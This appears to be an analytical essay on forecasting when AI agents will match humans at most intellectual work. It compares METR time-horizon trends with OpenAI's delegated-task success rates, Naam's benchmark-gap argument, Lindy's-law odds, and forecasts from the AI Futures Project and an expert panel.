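| 4 | 2.92 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 2 of 5 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 2.92 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2 of 5 |
| 8 | 3.97 | 3.81 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 1.92 | 3 of 5 |
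| 10 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 1.76 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 2.18 | 3 of 5 |

The average rises smoothly and passes 1 halfway through year 5, when AI has reached human level in only two of the five types, because very high ability in coding and mathematics makes up for low ability elsewhere. AI doesn't reach human level on most types until year 8, when it does so in data analysis. It never reaches human level in management or negotiation, and the average doesn't show this.

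Suppose that data analysis levelled off at 0.9 instead of 2. AI would never reach human level on most types of task, yet the average would barely change. It would be 1.45 instead of 1.48 in year 6, and 1.98 instead of 2.18 in year 10. With any real measurement error, a forecaster who saw only the average in year 6 could not tell the two cases apart.

A slowdown in the average can be just as misleading. The average rises by 0.65 between years 4 and 6 but only 0.26 between years 8 and 10, mainly because coding and mathematics are close to their ceilings. Negotiation improves faster in those last two years than ever before. If employers cared most about the remaining tasks, progress on those tasks could speed up while the average rose more slowly.

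Changing the scale can also change when the average score crosses 1, but not when the curve for each type of work crosses human level. Counting the curves that have crossed is therefore more reliable than averaging scores, though the count still depends on how one divides work into types.

For some tasks, it is unclear what matching people would mean. Barak notes that most voters care more about whether a politician shares their values than about competence. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Braverman similarly argues that mathematicians should decide what happens to their field instead of just asking what AI will do to it. People may keep making such decisions themselves even if AI becomes better at everything involved in them. If AI systems never become politicians for that reason, it would not mean that their ability has levelled off.

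## Progress on checkable tasks and on work that needs judgment

AI has improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. If AI needs that kind of checking to improve quickly, its ability at management, negotiation and much of scientific research could level off below that of humans while benchmark scores keep rising. This is the best current argument that progress will level off before AI agents match humans on most intellectual tasks. It became easier to test in November 2026, when METR reported results on tasks that need judgment and OpenAI published success rates for work that its researchers give to AI agents.

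### Why reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. A software test can provide one in seconds at almost no cost. When a researcher chooses which idea to pursue, it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and the outcome also depends on luck and on how well other people did the work.

Unreliable grading makes training less efficient. Suppose one approach to a problem succeeds 60% of the time and another succeeds 50% of the time. A perfect grader would pass 60% and 50% of the attempts, a difference of ten points. A grader that is right only 70% of the time would pass 54% and 50%. The difference shrinks to four points, so telling the two approaches apart takes about six times as many attempts.

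People also find mistakes sooner in fields with clear standards, while a poor choice of research direction could go unnoticed for years. For example, OpenAI withdrew three of its October mathematics manuscripts the day after publishing them because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Benchmarks tend to use the same kinds of tasks as RL, because benchmark makers also need to score thousands of attempts cheaply. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. METR (2026) also explains in a January note on the limitations of time horizons that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. Work that nobody expects AI to do soon is therefore rare in its tests, which probably makes progress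 look faster than it is across all work.

The evidence that AI progress has sped up has the same limitation. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without external tools, though it had too little early data to be sure of detecting one. A computer can score those problems too, so automatic checking doesn't guarantee fast progress. Epoch AI suggests developers haven't aimed their recent RL training at that kind of test.

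Weak vision can limit AI even on tasks that are easy to check. METR's January note reports that time horizons are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. So a large gap in performance between two kinds of task doesn't by itself show that the need for judgment is the cause.

### METR's judgment tasks

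The November update from Kinniment and colleagues included open-ended tasks related to AI research. In one, models designed AI evaluations that METR could use, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR graded the AI models' evaluation designs against a bar. Newsroom America reports that models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". But Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar, and both report that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The two accounts could both be right if the bar is lower than the standard METR would require before using a design.

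Either way, the models improved on this task within a year, which counts against the idea that RL on checkable tasks produces no gains elsewhere. But a few grades can't show whether improvement is speeding up or slowing down, and nobody can convert them into a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

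METR saw a similar contrast in individual models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no previously tested public model had. On a more open-ended research task, the same model judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. By September, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

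Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The results fit his view that high test scores are a poor guide to economic change. They fit a forecast of faster change almost as well, because a model that has only just met the required standard after a year of rapid improvement may be well above it a year later. Kapoor says a fuller understanding will take much more work.

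### OpenAI's record of delegated work

A company's records of ordinary work avoid some of the problems of benchmarks, because nobody chose the tasks for being easy to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers research tasks that its staff delegated to AI agents. The Rundown AI gives these rates for tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
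|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates at least doubled in seven months. They are still far lower than a reader might expect from METR's chart, which shows agents succeeding about half the time on tasks that take people a week. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on real assignments than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check.

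Success also varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *TechRadar* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs trained models. A computer can test whether inference code runs quickly and gives correct output, so some checkable work is also hard, and the results don't fit a simple divide between checkable work and work that needs judgment.

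OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If OpenAI kept that rule in November, its success rates mostly describe work with a fairly clear result and provide little evidence about the judgment calls that matter most to this dispute.

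According to the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the preceding months. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with the interventions, but a system that finishes a third of day-long tasks unaided is well short of a competent professional.

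People still make most of the larger decisions. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced up to August. In interviews for the November report, staff criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas OpenAI sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas. These are a few people's impressions, but they suggest that the agents are beginning to contribute to more than routine coding.

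### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

The mix of tasks that researchers delegated changed between March and October, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not come entirely from better models. To use invented numbers, suppose agents succeed at 70% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of difficult ones in both months. If routine tasks rise from 22% to 60% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, as OpenAI observed, even though the agents are no better than before.

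Researchers probably learned which assignments suit an agent, but they also gave agents more ambitious work as the models improved. OpenAI's September report found that higher-level and longer tasks were becoming more common. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this shift, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If the tasks became harder, agents improved more than the success rates indicate.

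OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving its March model a sample of October's tasks. Without such a comparison, the rates are good evidence of how useful agents are to the company now, but weaker evidence of how fast the agents are improving.

Anthropic's figures have a similar problem. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic relied partly on Claude's own ratings to decide which tasks qualified. The increase is large, but it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rates.

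### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam uses the internal data to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated what AI can do. He used OpenAI's and Google's figures to estimate their models' time horizons at 80% success, which Faisal gives as about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam then converted the same models' Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores into the horizons METR's trend would predict. These were roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times his estimate, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times his estimate.

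OpenAI's published success rates are enough for a rough check. METR's formula for the chance of success has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, so two success rates determine both. Treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long gives:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

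The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's adjusted figure. The table can also be used to check his claim that the gap is growing. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's horizons would have grown 3.8-fold over the same seven months. Horizons on real work therefore fell behind METR's by a factor of three at 80% success, but only 1.5 at 50%.

The 80% figure is much less reliable. Agents succeeded at fewer than half of the tasks in both groups, so estimating the length at which they would succeed 80% of the time requires extrapolating far beyond the data. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have barely changed. OpenAI's data on shorter tasks would help, but any estimate at 80% is sensitive to the slope, and errors in the estimated task lengths make the slope look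 shallower than it is.

A time horizon may not mean much for some kinds of work. METR's January note cites SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Price should be a fair proxy for the hours a job takes, and if longer jobs are no harder for a model, there is no particular length at which it starts to fail.

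Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. METR's measured trend can account for at most a 2.2-fold increase, because horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by that much between June and October, and the gap would have grown equally only if horizons in real work had not grown at all. The rest must come from the forecasts in Naam's comparison, which rose faster than METR's measurements. One of these, *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which progress speeds up sharply, overstated the horizons by a factor of more than 100.

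### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to critics who say the ECI may not be the ideal measure. About five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the horizon, so a conversion error could shift his results. But removing a 33-fold gap would take an error of about 25 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

METR's direct measurements also show a large gap. GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 50% success was about 40 hours. METR's 80% horizons have been a tenth to a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, so GPT-6 Astra's would be four to eight hours, or 15 to 30 times Naam's 16 minutes. His figure of 33 is therefore a little high but reasonable. He also estimates that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. Those larger ratios depend much more on the conversion.

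Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that data from those two companies understate what the best AI can do. This matters for the comparison with the best model on 1 September, but not for the ratios of 33 and 41, which each compare models from the same company. Anthropic's lead among released models is also far too small to explain a 33-fold gap, which is five doublings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points above GPT-6 Astra on the index, which is equivalent to one doubling. Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead, but outsiders can't tell from METR's redacted assessment. Naam reasonably asks Anthropic to publish figures like OpenAI's.

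Critics also point out that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for a bug fix when the bug is somewhere else, or for an improvement that doesn't exist. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in each group were impossible, the October success rates on the remaining tasks would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon would double to about 34 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, agents could not reach 80% success at any task length, however capable they were. A human researcher would fail at those tasks too, so failing them doesn't show that AI is below human level. To compare agents with people, OpenAI would need to measure how often its researchers succeed at the same tasks.

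Familiarity with the work may explain even more of the gap. It made METR's staff 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. Most of METR's tasks are ones a newcomer could start on, whereas OpenAI's researchers delegate work from projects they know well. If OpenAI's length estimates assume that knowledge, a task OpenAI estimates at three hours might take a skilled outsider 15 to 54 hours. At 50% success, METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times the one implied by OpenAI's October rates, so a difference in familiarity could account for much or all of the gap. The gap would still matter, because employers compare an agent with staff who know the project.

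By contrast, ErnestScribbler estimates that METR's human timings are off by a factor of 2.3, which is too small to explain the gap. That estimate covers METR's older results, and Faisal notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates.

### Small errors in long tasks

Rare slips on easy steps can ruin a long task, even when an agent's judgment is good. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it has an even chance of completing 23 steps. At 99%, it has the same chance of completing 69. Agents do catch some of their mistakes, so they do better than this on real tasks. But the calculation shows how a modest improvement in reliability can let agents complete much longer tasks without any improvement in judgment.

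Poor visual perception probably causes some of these mistakes, and METR gives it as one reason for models' short time horizons on computer-use tasks. A computer can check whether a model has read a diagram correctly, so developers can train models directly to do this better. Poor perception is therefore a weaker reason to expect a lasting limit on progress than the difficulty of grading research plans.

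Naam's choice of the 80% horizon over the 50% horizon makes sense, because an employer has to plan for failures. But a slow rise in the 80% horizon could be due to errors that developers know how to reduce.

### A lag, a widening gap or a plateau

AI's performance on real work could trail its performance on benchmarks by a fixed time. If the time horizon on real work is always 18 times shorter but doubles just as often, it reaches each length 4.2 doublings later, or 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Even Naam's ratio of 33 would mean a lag of only about 18 months. If the lag is constant, benchmarks are a good measure of how fast AI is improving at real work, but they overstate how much of it AI can already do.

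The gap could also be widening because AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's rates imply that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months from March to October. If that pace continued, the lag would keep growing, and AI would still reach human level, but later than benchmark trends suggest.

In the most pessimistic case, ability at real work is approaching a ceiling. If October had been the inflection point of a logistic curve, the 50% horizon at OpenAI could never exceed twice its October value. By October 2027 the three cases would look very different:

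| Course of progress in real work | 50% horizon in October 2027 |
|---|---|
| Constant lag, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 hours |
| Widening gap, doubling every five months | 12 hours |
| Plateau, with October 2026 as the inflection point | under 4.5 hours |

The data up to October 2026 don't show whether the lag is constant or slowly widening. If it had stayed constant since March, the October success rates would have been about 52% and 41% instead of 46% and 35%. A change in what researchers delegated could easily account for six points in either direction. Naam may be right that the lag is widening, but his case depends heavily on the 80% horizons, which are the hardest to estimate.

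The success rates at least doubled, which makes a plateau before October much less likely for the kind of work OpenAI counted. If progress had already leveled off by then, the change in delegated tasks would have to explain the whole increase, even though researchers were also giving agents more ambitious assignments. The data can't rule out a later plateau, because progress can be close to its fastest just before it starts to slow.

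There is less evidence about work that only people can judge. OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its September analysis, and METR has only a few judgment tasks. METR's grades for evaluation design rose over the past year, so AI was still improving at that task. To test for a plateau, experts would need to grade successive models' work on a fixed set of real assignments without knowing which model or person produced it. Some of those assignments would need to have results that take months to become clear.

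## Estimating which comes first

If time horizons keep doubling at the current rate, arithmetic gives the date when they will reach any chosen length. Lindy's law then gives a rough estimate of the chance that the trend will last until that date. The calculation below is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to human level.

### The race in numbers

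This estimate starts from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, with a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. It uses a 2,000-hour horizon as a proxy for human level, meaning that an agent would complete half of the projects that take a person a working year. That is 50 times the current horizon, or 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months. Counting from December 2026, AI would reach that level in August 2028.

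Agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. If their time horizon on real work stays 33 times shorter, as Naam estimates for OpenAI, they will need another five doublings, which would add about 18 months and move the date to early 2030.

Under Lindy's law, a trend that has lasted a months has an a/(a + s) chance of lasting another s months. The fast trend that began in January 2024 is 35 months old, so it has a 63% chance of lasting 20 more months and a 48% chance of lasting 38. The trend that began with GPT-2 in February 2019 is 94 months old, so it has an 82% chance of lasting 20 more months and a 71% chance of lasting 38.

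The second pair of figures is too high because it combines the age of the older trend with the speed of the newer one. Since 2019, horizons have doubled only about every seven months. At that pace, the threshold is 40 months away, or 75 months if the shortfall is included. A 94-month-old trend has a 70% chance of lasting another 40 months and a 56% chance of lasting another 75. The two trends therefore give fairly similar odds when each trend's age is combined with its own speed.

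| Assumptions | Time needed | Threshold reached | Fast trend lasts | Trend since 2019 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 20 months | August 2028 | 63% | 82% |
| 10,000 hours instead | 29 months | spring 2029 | 55% | 77% |
| 2,000 hours, 33-fold shortfall | 38 months | early 2030 | 48% | 71% |
| 10,000 hours, 33-fold shortfall | 47 months | late 2030 | 43% | 67% |
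| 2,000 hours, shortfall starts at 33-fold and widens | 53 months | spring 2031 | 40% | 64% |
| 2,000 hours, doubling every seven months | 40 months | spring 2030 | already over | 70% |
| The same, with a 33-fold shortfall | 75 months | early 2033 | already over | 56% |

In the row with a widening shortfall, horizons on real work double every five months, while METR's keep doubling every 3.6 months. The five-month pace is about what OpenAI's success rates imply.

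Errors in METR's measurements matter less than these choices. The timing errors that ErnestScribbler examined would move the first row by only a few months. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats every doubling as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption was wrong for short tasks, and nobody has tested it for tasks anywhere near 2,000 hours long.

The threshold itself could be far too high or too low. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

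Cotra gives a reason to set the threshold lower. Very few tasks are a year long in the way that fixing one bug is an hour long. A year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size by dividing them up. She doubts this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. If the threshold were two months, or about 333 hours of work, agents would reach it on METR's tasks in 11 months, and the fast trend would have a 76% chance of lasting that long.

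The calculation also mixes two success rates. Naam's 33-fold shortfall is for 80% success, while the 40-hour horizon is for 50%. At 50% the shortfall is about 18-fold, which moves the date three months earlier, to late 2029. For an employer who insists on 80% success, the calculation has to start from the 16-minute horizon that Naam estimates for real work at OpenAI. Reaching 2,000 hours from 16 minutes takes 12.9 doublings, or almost four years at 3.6 months each. But the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew only about 1.3-fold between March and October. If it is growing that slowly, reaching 2,000 hours takes 20 years. That growth rate is the least certain number in OpenAI's data, and it affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

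### If the bend comes first

The percentages in the table are the chances that AI reaches the threshold before the trend changes. The chance that AI ever reaches it is higher, because many such changes would only delay it.

Suppose the fast trend ends after ten months, when the horizon on METR's tasks is about 270 hours. If horizons then double every seven months, they reach 2,000 hours in the middle of 2029, ten months later than if the fast trend had continued. If they double only every 21.5 months, roughly the rate that better hardware alone would sustain, they reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2032. They would fail to reach it only if they stopped growing below that level.

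The 37% chance of an early change covers very different futures, including some speed-ups. If horizons still grew fast enough to reach the threshold eventually in half of these futures, the overall chance of reaching it would be about 82% rather than 63%.

Lindy's law also doesn't account for the limits on spending. Spending growth will probably have to slow around 2030 unless AI is close to human level by then. In the first row of the table, agents reach the threshold well before 2030, but in the rows with a shortfall they reach it at about the time spending growth would have to slow, or later. The shortfall therefore probably lowers the odds by more than the 18 months it adds would suggest.

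### Published forecasts

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work, which is a much higher standard than matching competent professionals on most tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

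Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gave an estimate of July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty was treated. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and using engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from AI doing more of the research.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods extend recent trends, several of them from the same company. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the forecasts most. METR says that much of the redacted evidence behind the assessment could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain what to conclude from it.

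The AI Futures Project's full model gives an even earlier median, February 2027, but this figure deserves less weight. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. The median therefore comes from futures that were very unlikely under the model and may be unrealistic in other ways too. Also requiring the speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May makes the forecast later.

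OpenAI has a goal rather than a forecast. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it planned to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean AI that handles entire research projects by itself. OpenAI's report of September 2026 gives the date as March 2028 and describes a system that works under human supervision. OpenAI could meet that goal with a system well short of a Superhuman AI Researcher, so its date is not really a later forecast of the same event.

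The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is made up of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the panel's survey from April and May. The survey asked about a commercial system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The milestone counts as reached when most of the panel agree that such a system exists.

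The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 75% chance that it happens before 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by about 2058.

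### Why the dates are more than 20 years apart

The panel's milestone covers every office occupation, while Lifland and colleagues' covers only one, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay the panel's milestone for years. But the difference in definition can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts, because Lifland and colleagues also give about even odds that AI will automate all white-collar work before 2028. They expect the broad milestone to follow the narrow one within months.

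One question in the same survey left almost no room for disagreement about definitions. It asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The best system at the time had that success rate on tasks that take an expert 1.5 hours. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours in January 2027. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037.

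The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 helps to separate doubt about the recent pace from an expectation of a later slowdown. The median expert predicted an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months, matching the old trend rather than the new one. Reaching eight hours would then take only 1.2 more doublings. If those take until 2030, each takes at least 29 months. The experts' answers therefore imply that progress would first return to its old pace and then slow to a quarter of that pace. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to between 10 and 20 months per doubling.

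Putting these numbers into the race calculation shows roughly how much each disagreement matters. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that any new pace replaces the old one.

| Assumption | Threshold reached |
|---|---|
| 2,000 hours on METR's tasks, doubling every 3.6 months | August 2028 |
| Real work instead, with a 33-fold shortfall | early 2030 |
| Horizons double every seven months | early 2033 |
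| Progress bends, and horizons double every 29 months | late 2052 |

The last date is close to the experts' median, partly by luck, because 2,000 hours was an arbitrary choice. In this example, counting real work adds a year and a half, distrust of the recent trend adds three years, and the bend adds almost 20. A lasting slowdown, without any ceiling, is enough to move the forecast from 2033 to 2052.

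The shares depend on the order of the steps, because at one doubling every 29 months, a 33-fold shortfall takes 12 years to close instead of 18 months. The definition therefore matters much more to someone who expects slow progress than to someone who expects fast progress. The medians also come from separate questions, and people who are very unsure tend to give late medians because they spread their estimates over many decades. But the answers to the eight-hour question leave little doubt that most of the panel expected the trend to slow soon.

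METR's results soon exceeded the first part of that forecast. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, almost what the experts had predicted for the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably four to eight hours. The expected bend after 2026 is still untested.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

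Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters did, but he still underestimated it. He expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted such progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

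Cotra's January forecast for 2026 was too low because she chose a number between the old trend and the new one, unsure whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. Todd says he did the same. Less than two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. If horizons keep growing at the current pace from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, they will reach about 80 hours by the end of December. Her second forecast may be slightly too high, but it is much closer than her first.

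Forecasts of a plateau have done worse, and the Wharton team's failed within weeks.

Some people have also expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) said he had seen fairly good arguments that much larger RL runs could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes. He then expected too little, having seen no large jumps in 2025. According to Mowshowitz, he predicted that AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR's assessment pointed to about 1.7.

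The best-known forecast of rapid arrival is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. One of the authors, Scott Alexander, also wrote *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the measurable predictions of AI 2027, a scenario they had co-written. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was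 earning about $65 billion.

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. The first revision, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. A forecaster whose revisions keep going the same way has probably been reacting too slowly. But the next revision need not go that way too, since the November one was large and was based on a single report.

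In this record, people who trusted the trend did better, but that is weaker evidence than the number of failed forecasts suggests, because most of the forecasts failed for the same reason. The faster growth since 2024 continued, and dozens of forecasters didn't expect it to, much as the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power year after year. Extending a trend works until the trend bends, so a good record up to December 2026 can't show that the trend will last until August 2028.

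The questions Todd scored are also mostly about benchmarks and revenue. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. That is consistent with AI being much further from human level across most work than its test scores imply.

Company goals have a shorter track record. OpenAI reached its research-intern goal on time, by its own measurements. In October 2025, it announced a goal of building an automated researcher by March 2028. If Todd's rule for company leaders also holds over longer periods, that researcher could arrive at any time between March 2028 and early 2033.
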